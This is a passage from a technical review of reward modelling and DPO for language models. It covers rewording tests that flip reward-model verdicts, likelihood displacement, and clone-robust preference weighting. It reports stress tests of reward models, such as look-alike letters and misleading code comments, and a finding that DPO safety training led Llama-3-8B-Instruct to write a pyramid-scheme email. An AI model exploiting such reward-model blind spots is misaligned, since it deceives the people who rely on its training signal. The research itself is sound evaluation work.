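Training the representation and the scores together doesn't guarantee a good balance either. Dong, Yu and Poupart analyse a loop in which each round fits a reward model and then shifts the pool of answers towards those that score well, much as RLHF does. From one round to the next, e changes by the covariance between a pair's squared error and the extra weight the pair receives, and the fitting doesn't control whether that covariance is positive or negative. The loop can settle only where the reward model gives every remaining answer the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds,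 embedding loss and total loss both grew. These results depend on the shifting pool, so they don't show that ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons goes wrong in the same way.

The theory barely covers reward models that draw too fine a distinction. A detailed representation lets a model score two paraphrases differently but doesn't make it do so. If people choose each paraphrase half the time, enough comparisons would teach the model to score them equally. The error arises only when the data are scarce or lopsided, for instance when the better answers in the training set also happen to be longer.

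### Rewordings that change the verdict

Real preference data are scarce and lopsided, and the effect is easy to find. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited RewardBench's answer pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Nine edits use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text; ten imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors; and nine target code, mathematics or safety. They then checked how often ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer. The table gives accuracy, in percent, before and after some of the edits.

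| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Slips to a neighboring key | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Formats of math answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
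| "Bad" comments on the good code, "good" on the bad | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Some of the drops are not similarity errors. Swapping in look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one, is invisible to a reader but turns familiar words into strings that are rare in the model's training data, so the model may fail to recognize them. The misleading comments are designed to mislead the model. Paraphrases are the most relevant test, though a language model wrote them and some may have changed the meaning.

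In RewardBench, every correct math answer has its result in a box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Reward models that lose 14 to 22 points when the formats are swapped had evidently learned to rely on the box, so some of the high scores on the original test overstate how well the models recognize correct mathematics. The ranking of models is also unreliable, since the best of the seven models that output a score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

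As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores. They used data in which people had rated single answers, had a language model paraphrase each answer, and minimised

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating, y the original answer, ỹ its paraphrase and α = 10. Suppose people rated an answer 4, and the model gives 4 to the original and 3 to the paraphrase. The rating part of the loss is 0, but the paraphrase part is 10, so training pulls the two scores together. The next table compares this model with a standard one, again in percent. "Chat Hard" contains conversations in which the difference between the answers is subtle.

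| RewardBench category | Standard, original pairs | With penalty, original pairs | Standard, edited pairs | With penalty, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty helped with edits that look nothing like paraphrases, which suggests that the model came to rely less on surface features in general. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy from original to edited pairs in Chat Hard shrank by about half, but more than half of that reduction, and all of the reduction in the safety category, came from lower accuracy on the original pairs.

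They also used the models to pick the best of 64 answers. A language model judge preferred the answer picked by the model with the penalty to the standard model's pick in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so human judges would have made a stronger test.

Later work found the same weakness elsewhere. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports that reward models lose more confidence when the wording of an answer changes than when the prompt contains ordinary noise. Jeung and colleagues tested models that score a robot's progress towards a goal from recordings, using 2,390 recordings and about nine rewordings of the goal for each. When the rewording described a desired result instead of an action, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave 30% of the recordings a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. That figure counts a recording if any one of the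 nine wordings caused a contradiction, and the rate for a single rewording is about 10%. Model size made no consistent difference. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters gave contradictory scores on 26%, 19% and 26% of recordings.

Two small models trained specifically to score robots did so on only 9% and 11%, and they were also the most accurate. But their developers had also assembled the collection that the test recordings came from, so the models had an advantage on this kind of material.

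### Small errors that go unnoticed

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test for the opposite error. It has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Both answers usually come from the same language model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognizing output from a stronger model. In the chat section, the incorrect answer is the correct one with factual errors inserted. In mathematics and code, it is a failed attempt at the same problem.

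Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers comparisons where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers those where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers those where the incorrect answer does.

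Normal accuracy is the cleaner measure of whether a reward model notices small errors, because hard accuracy combines both kinds of mistake. In the Schrödinger example, a longer version of the wrong sentence, with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, higher than the correct sentence. The added clause raised the score by 0.19 points, and the factual error lowered it by 0.01.

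In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 70.1% accuracy but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, scoring 28.4% on those in mathematics. Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of reward models trained on a much larger and more carefully selected set of preferences, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists their results beside those of a model trained on the older Skywork data.

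| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, best in 2024 | 70.1 | 46.6 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the older data | 66.9 | 42.4 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

The first and last models in the table share a base model, so an eight-billion-parameter network can represent most of the differences in this test. The earlier model's training did not give those differences enough weight. The gap between the two newer models shows that the base model still matters.

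A reward model that scores 96% may still miss many small mistakes. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models had more trouble detecting factual errors that arose naturally than those a language model made on request. The chat section of RM-Bench uses errors made on request, and its answers are fairly short, averaging under 500 tokens even in the longest style. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with a single factual or safety error planted at different points.

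### Does curing one error worsen the other?

Penalizing a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently can also make it less sensitive to factual errors. Suppose the model computes a linear score from two features, each with a weight of 1, and paraphrasing an answer changes the features by (2, 0). The penalty pushes the first weight towards 0. If a factual error changes the features by (0, 1), its effect on the score stays the same. But if the encoder represents a changed fact much like a changed wording, so that the error changes the features by (2, 0.1), its effect falls from 2.1 to 0.1 when the first weight reaches 0. The harm depends on how well the representation separates changes of wording from changes of fact, and the text encoders in the first section separated them poorly.

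The lower accuracy of Wu and colleagues' model on the original pairs fits this account, but the model would also lose accuracy if it had stopped relying on the boxed answers, because the box gives the answer away in those pairs. Their figures don't separate the two effects.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained against both errors at once. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers so that one of those qualities gets better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the opposite lesson, the method attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Since neither answers it, the reward model should treat them as tied, and an extra loss,

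−½[log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)],

is lowest when their scores are equal. They avoided relying on paraphrases for these ties, because a rewrite can alter the content by accident.

When Gemma 3 27B did the rewriting, the reward model's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 67.9% on a reconstruction of reWordBench. Accuracy also rose from 63.4% to 68.8% on Chat Hard, RewardBench's subset of subtle comparisons, so the model became more stable under rewording without getting worse at fine distinctions. A rival method that also adds artificial training pairs reached 72.0% on Chat Hard but scored lower on the rewordings.

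A gentler approach is to give suspicious training examples less weight. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the surface of each preferred answer, such as its formatting or tone, and measures how much the reward model's preference shifts. Pairs with a large shift then count for less in training. On RM-Bench, this raised a four-billion-parameter model's normal accuracy from 74.4% to 78.2% and its hard accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, while easy accuracy barely changed. The gain in normal accuracy is the most informative because both answers in those comparisons have the same style. Fixing the example weights before training, when the model had not yet picked up any shortcuts, gave worse results than no reweighting.

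However, a reward model can be stable under rewording and still miss errors. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rewording hardly changed their scores. One model strongly penalised inconsistent numbers but missed invented assumptions, such as a sudden claim that two unknowns are both greater than 20. The other penalised all the planted errors, but weakly.

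All these methods need someone to decide which differences matter. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes that decision explicit. Its judge is a language model that compares two answers. It writes a list of their differences, labels each one material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria and then picks a winner. In training, the judge gets a reward only if it picks the right winner, and the size of the reward depends on how well its differences and criteria match a verified list.

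The eight-billion-parameter version scored 82.6% on Chat Hard, the highest of the models compared, but 89.4% on ordinary chat, lower than almost all the others. Its 76.1% on RM-Bench was also the highest in the comparison, which left out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

One rule treats a difference as material if it affects factual correctness, valid reasoning or an explicit instruction. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. An overseer who finds a long answer tiring to read, but never mentioned length in the prompt, would disagree, so even a judge that follows the rule perfectly would draw too coarse a distinction for that overseer.

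## Why can training on two similar answers promote their opposite?

A reward model that wrongly treats different answers as alike, or similar answers as different, gives some of them the wrong score. DPO, by contrast, directly changes the probabilities of answers, which must add up to one. If the answer a person preferred becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely, and one of them may mean the opposite.

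Several research groups had noticed that DPO often makes preferred answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect "likelihood displacement". It occurs when the average log probability of the preferred answers falls even though training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

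### A loss that rewards only the gap

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

where π gives the current model's probabilities, π_ref gives the starting model's, and β sets the scale. The loss depends only on how much the gap between the two log probabilities has grown since the start.

With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 if the preferred answer's log probability rises by 10 and the rejected answer's stays the same. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer's log probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15.

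*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely. Raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.5 to 1 widens the gap in log-probability between the two answers by only log 2, or about 0.69, but lowering the rejected answer's probability towards zero can widen it without limit.

### Yes, No and Never on a line

The loss permits displacement, but the model's geometry determines whether it happens and which answers become more likely. To choose its next token, a language model computes a hidden state h from the text so far and takes the dot product of h with a fixed-length vector w for each token. The probability of a token is exp(w · h) divided by the sum of exp(w · h) over all tokens.

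In an invented model with only three tokens and one dimension, let Yes be at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2, with h starting at 0. A person prefers No to Never. The gap between their log probabilities is (w_No − w_Never) · h, so widening it means moving h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. If training moves h from 0 to 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
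| Yes | 1 | 33% | 84% |
| No | −1 | 33% | 11% |
| Never | −2 | 33% | 4% |

"No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", so the loss has fallen. But both have lost most of their probability to "Yes", which lies furthest in the direction of the move.

In general, when h moves, a token's log probability changes in proportion to

(w − w̄) · (w⁺ − w⁻),

where w̄ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. At the start w̄ is −2/3, so the value is 5/3 for Yes, −1/3 for No and −4/3 for Never. A preferred token loses probability whenever the average token lies further than it does in the direction of w⁺ − w⁻.

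Training the model to prefer No to Yes would move h the other way. At h = −1, Yes has 4%, No 26% and Never 71%. No has still lost probability, but mostly to Never, which is also a refusal, so this displacement is benign.

The example leaves out the effect of training on the token vectors themselves. Razin and colleagues show that changes to these vectors push the preferred token's probability up by an amount proportional to the squared length of h. They also prove that if h stays fixed and each answer is one token, training on a single prompt can't lower the preferred token's probability. In the example, h starts at zero, so the upward push is absent at first. The example is also unusually harsh. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but here No lies between the other two tokens, so no value of h can make it the most likely.

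### One prompt, one token

To test whether real models behave this way, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. They trained three models for one pass on single-token answers such as Yes, No and Sure. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair and excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

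The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs, and the notable tokens that gained.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of no | Yes |
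| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two answers in the pair were similar, as the geometry predicts. But their gains mostly didn't last. In OLMo-1B, five steps of training to prefer No to Never raised the probability of Yes by an average of 0.40. By step 25, nearly all the gains had gone to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. In Gemma-2B, Yeah or yes was among the three fastest-rising tokens in only a few of the ten runs, and by step 100 No itself had gained 0.84. The large falls in the table therefore partly reflect a model switching to another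 spelling of the same word.

The result also depends on the earlier training. When the researchers skipped it, training on No over Never still made Yes more likely in Gemma-2B, but not in OLMo-1B. The single-prompt runs show that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long answers, which earlier work had suggested as causes.

### A similarity score for longer answers

With longer answers, the hidden states matter as well as the token vectors. A model computes one hidden state for each token it predicts. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states for the preferred answer and S⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

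CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺.

The score measures how far the rejected answer extends in the preferred answer's direction, compared with how far the preferred answer itself does. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The exact formula gives each pair of hidden states its own coefficient, but the researchers replaced all the coefficients with 1 after finding that more than 69% were positive on average.

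"Similarity" is unusual here in that an identical answer doesn't get the highest score. If S⁺ is (2, 0), a rejected answer at (0, 2) gives a score of −4, an identical answer gives 0, and one at (3, 0) gives 2. So the most harmful rejected answer is one whose vector points the same way as S⁺ but is longer. An identical answer does no harm, because the two terms in the DPO loss cancel. The score also isn't symmetric, since swapping the answers at (2, 0) and (3, 0) changes it from 2 to −3.

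The researchers tested the score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures failed to predict these losses. When the researchers chose groups by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, or by the dot product of the answers' final hidden states, the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group.

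Part of the score's success may come from length. Nearly all the dot products between hidden states are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms, and the highest-scoring pairs often have rejected answers longer than the preferred ones. Neither rival measure was the difference in length, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the rest of what the score measures. For filtering data, the researchers used a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages.

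### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had the model write two answers to each of about 370 unsafe requests, such as one for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers got the same label, a reward model chose between them.

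The models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. One pass of DPO then cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on new requests fell similarly. Llama had refused the pyramid-scheme request twice before training, but afterwards it wrote the email.

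Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rates. This is the clearest evidence of the effect, because every preferred answer was a refusal. The result suggests that the risk grows as a model gets safer, since a model that nearly always refuses will produce mostly such pairs.

They compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.
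- **A supervised term.** They added −λ log π(y⁺) to the loss, which rewards the preferred answer's own probability.
- **Different pairs.** They used answers written by a range of models, each pair having one refusal and one non-refusal according to human labels.

Filtering and the supervised term both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. The next table gives the average change in the log probability of the preferred answers.

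| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

After filtering, the models refused more often even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability. That probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The supervised term raised the probability of the preferred answers but improved refusals less. So a developer who tracks only the preferred answer's probability could worry about harmless training or miss where the rest of the probability went.

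The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, and the experiment didn't compare it with a random set of the same size. Training on less data could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign, and they don't claim that DPO usually does this kind of damage.

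### Repairs to the loss

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected answer. They multiply its term in the loss by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − f β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

They prove that one small step then leaves the preferred answer's log probability higher than DPO would, by (1 − f) times a quantity that depends on how similarly the two answers respond to changes in the model's parameters. That quantity was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked. The drawback is usually a smaller gap between the answers.

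The two answers in a pair can be very alike. In one UltraFeedback pair, both say "Female." If the two strings are identical, the pair has no effect under ordinary DPO, while DPO-Shift makes the shared answer more likely. In the three-token example, f = 0.9 would only reduce the first push on h from 1 to 0.87, still towards Yes. The direction reverses when f drops below 0.25.

The repair did raise the preferred answers' probability. With f = 0.95, perplexity on them (roughly, how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step) was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. The evidence that the repair also led to better answers is weaker. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations that an AI judge scores out of 10, only 10 of the 32 combinations of model and setting beat DPO. The best setting for Llama 3 8B scored 6.74, against 6.51 for DPO. Yang and colleagues also report higher win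 rates in direct comparisons, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favors a method that keeps such answers likely.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give an explanation that doesn't involve similarity. DPO is supposed to penalise any drift from the starting model, but they show that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the data. Under that narrower penalty, the ideal solution cuts both answers to at most 37% (1/e) of their starting probability, as long as some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. The result doesn't show that training reaches this solution.

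SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's in 34.7% of cases, and the SquaredPO model's in 51.0%. The two methods did about equally well after one pass, so the damage came from the later passes.

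In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that similar pairs contribute to displacement but object that filtering them out discards useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. Requiring both conditions removes the loophole in the DPO loss. They report better win rates than existing methods, and changes in probability consistent with less displacement. However, they count a pair as similar when the starting model gives both answers similar probabilities, which isn't what CHES measures.

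### Causes other than similarity

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* attributes displacement to a squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model. DPO lowered the log probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4, and raised that of the model's most likely answer by 5.9.

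The proof about fixed hidden states shows that squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because the push toward a one-token preferred answer always outweighs it. The proof doesn't cover longer answers or training on many prompts, where squeezing could add to the effect of similarity. Other pairs in the data can also contribute. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates from one pair affect related answers in others, and suggested this spillover as a possible cause.

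Training can damage a model even when the preferred answer's probability holds steady. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, using a form of DPO with a supervised term. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. The model's accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but its accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, a task the preference data didn't cover, fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan didn't train a version without the supervised term, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

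### How far is this a similarity mismatch?

In the three-token example, the model and the overseer agree about which answers are alike. The distances are 1 between No and Never, 2 between Yes and No, and 3 between Yes and Never. Most people would put the pairs in the same order. The rank correlation between their similarity judgments would be perfect, but the training still promotes Yes.

The overseer sees the preference for No over Never as a small correction of emphasis, since both answers still mean no. But the model has a single axis, on which a less emphatic refusal is a step towards agreement. If the model had a separate axis for emphasis, with Yes at (1, 0), No at (−1, 0) and Never at (−1, 1), the order of the distances would be the same, but training on this preference would move h to (0, −1). Yes and No would each rise to 42%, and Never would fall to 16%. So a test that only ranks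 pairs by similarity can't tell a safe encoding from a dangerous one. A useful test would also have to compare the directions of the differences between answers.

Measurements from Gemma-2B partly support this explanation. The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Training on this pair therefore pushes the model almost entirely in directions that have little to do with "No", though this doesn't show that those directions promote "Yes".

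The problem is not entirely specific to DPO. With the one-axis vectors, preferring No to Never would also raise the score that a linear reward model gives to Yes. Preferring No to Yes would lower it, so the human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal are safer to train on. When both answers are refusals, the label omits the most important thing the overseer knows about them, that either is better than complying.

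## How does similarity between the options change what a human choice reveals?

People's choices depend on how similar the options are, as well as on how good each one is. Reward models and DPO both learn from these choices but assume that only quality matters. Near-copies split choices between them and can count as extra votes in training data. People also find it easier to tell which of two options is better when the two are otherwise similar.

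### Red buses and blue buses

A standard model of choice gives each option o a positive value v(o) and assumes that a person picks it with probability

P(o) = v(o) / (sum of the values of all the options).

With two options and v = exp(r), the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available.

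The usual counterexample is a commuter who likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under the rule, the commuter would choose each of the three options a third of the time, so driving would fall from 50% to 33%. But a commuter who doesn't care about color would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

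Choices that break the independence rule can reveal which options a person sees as similar. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) counts two options as similar if the ratio of their choice probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. The two buses are similar because adding the car leaves them equally popular. The car and the red bus are not similar, because adding the blue bus changes their ratio. The method classifies each pair as similar or not, but doesn't measure how similar they are.

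### Discounting crowded options

The problem is worse for robots that learn from demonstrations, because a person who guides a robot's arm picks one path from a continuum of similar ones. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model called LESS that makes a path less likely the more crowded its neighborhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′.

Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its reward, and s(ξ, ξ′) is its similarity to another path. The integral adds up a path's similarity to all the paths the person could have chosen. Similarity depends on the distance d between the features of two paths:

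s = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

apart from a constant that cancels. The bandwidth σ sets how far similarity reaches, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the two buses are 1 apart and the car is 5 from each. With σ = 2, the model predicts that the commuter drives 47% of the time. With σ = 0.2, it treats the buses as unrelated, and driving falls to 33%. With σ = 20, it treats the car as almost another bus, and driving gets 34%.

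Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically by finding the value that makes a sample of paths most probable. Their published formula includes each path's similarity to itself, which would drive the bandwidth to zero, so the search must leave that term out or restrict the bandwidth in some other way.

An online experiment with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check, compared the standard model of human choice with LESS, a model that accounts for similarity between options. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, and 47.5% chose the left one. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two more equally short paths on the right. In this group 41% went left, compared with predictions of 23% from the standard model and 47.5% from LESS.

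The result clearly leans towards LESS, but the sample is small. The standard model's prediction differed significantly from the 41%, but the test treated the 47.5% from the first group of 40 people as exact. Allowing for chance in that group as well gives a p-value of about 0.08. The study also didn't test the bandwidth, because Bobu and colleagues assumed that the three right-hand paths were full duplicates. A similarity of about 0.65 between those paths would reproduce the 41%, but the sample is so small that almost any value from 0 to 1 is compatible with the data.

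A wrong choice model also distorts what a robot learns. Under the standard model, the robot learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, because many similar paths would have been equally good, and too much from one in a sparse region. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when the simulated people behaved as that model assumes. LESS therefore helps only to the extent that people treat similar paths as one option.

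When 12 people guided a real robot arm, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from single demonstrations in most tests, but less consistent ones from everyone's demonstrations combined. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the experiment couldn't show which conclusions were more accurate.

### Near-copies as extra votes

Preference data for language models usually consist of pairs, so a duplicate can't draw votes from a third answer within a single comparison. It can still distort the scores when developers fit one set of them to all the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn answer from the same set. This is essentially a voting rule called the Borda count. Each near-copy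 in the set adds another opponent, which can change the ranking.

Suppose ten annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Six rank them romance, art, food; three rank them art, food, romance; and one ranks them food, romance, art. The next table shows how often the romance and art descriptions each win, before and after someone adds a paraphrase of the food description.

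| Description | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average, three descriptions | Average with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 70% | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| Art | 30% | – | 90% | 60% | 70% |

Art now gets the higher score, even though no annotator changed their mind and 70% still prefer romance to art. The reversal depends on the annotators having different preferences. If they all followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the same scores, fitting it to enough data would recover those scores no matter how many copies the set contained.

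Near-copies are common in this kind of data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers to one prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, each worded in many ways. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the requirement into a definition. An answer is an approximate clone of another if the two are very close under some distance and every annotator values them almost equally. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has two results:

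1. The new answer and its neighbor get rewards within δ of each other.
2. No existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

The standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large rewards, provably doesn't meet this definition. A clone still adds a full set of comparisons, however close it is.

Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. It then multiplies the training loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the Paris example, if the food description and its paraphrase split one share between them, the averages return to what they were before, and romance comes first again.

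Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. The proof assumes that any annotator's values for two answers differ by at most a constant times the distance between the answers. It also assumes that the data show the true win rate for every pair, although in practice people compare most pairs once or not at all.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on real text, using GPT-4o-mini both to describe Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding clones changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art but barely changed the weighted method's scores. The test shows that the failure can occur with ordinary neural networks and text embeddings. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show how often clones cause this failure in real datasets.

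### Copies by whose measure?

The weights depend entirely on the distance between answers. In the first section, a text encoder placed a statement closer to a near-copy with the opposite opinion than to a paraphrase that agreed with it. Suppose the data contain exactly these three statements, and the method splits one share between any two that are near-copies:

| Weighting | Statement | Agreeing paraphrase | Opposite near-copy | Total for the statement's side |
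|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Overseer's distance | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Encoder's distance | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Weights based on the overseer's distance correct the imbalance between the two opinions, but weights based on the encoder's distance make it worse than it would be with no weighting. The proof doesn't help here, because its guarantee is useful only if annotators value close answers about equally, and they value these two very differently.

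The weights can also be erratic even when the distance is right. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with answers at three corners of a square, where the answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. When they add a clone at (0.9, 1), the clone gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025. Their guarantee still holds because it depends on the total weight of the two, but one annotator's comparison could count about 16 times as much as another's because of a trivial difference in wording.

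Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, require near-copies to have similar weights. They developed their method for social media feeds that someone floods with variants of one message, and mention human feedback as another use. It works with any distance:

1. Pick a threshold and link every two items that are closer than the threshold.
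2. Put items with exactly the same links into one group, give each group an equal share and divide the share within the group.
3. Repeat for every threshold up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

If two paraphrases are 0.1 apart, a third answer is 1 away from both, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, each paraphrase gets a 27% share and the third answer gets 47%. Adding more copies barely raises their combined share if they stay close together. Berriaud and colleagues do not prescribe a distance measure. They say the choice determines what counts as duplication and that people should agree on it openly.

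### When the only difference is small

Down-weighting near-copies has a drawback if the small difference between them matters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies reward models that can rank one answer above another even though every judge prefers the second. The judges are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each one's score is a linear function of a fixed representation of the answer.

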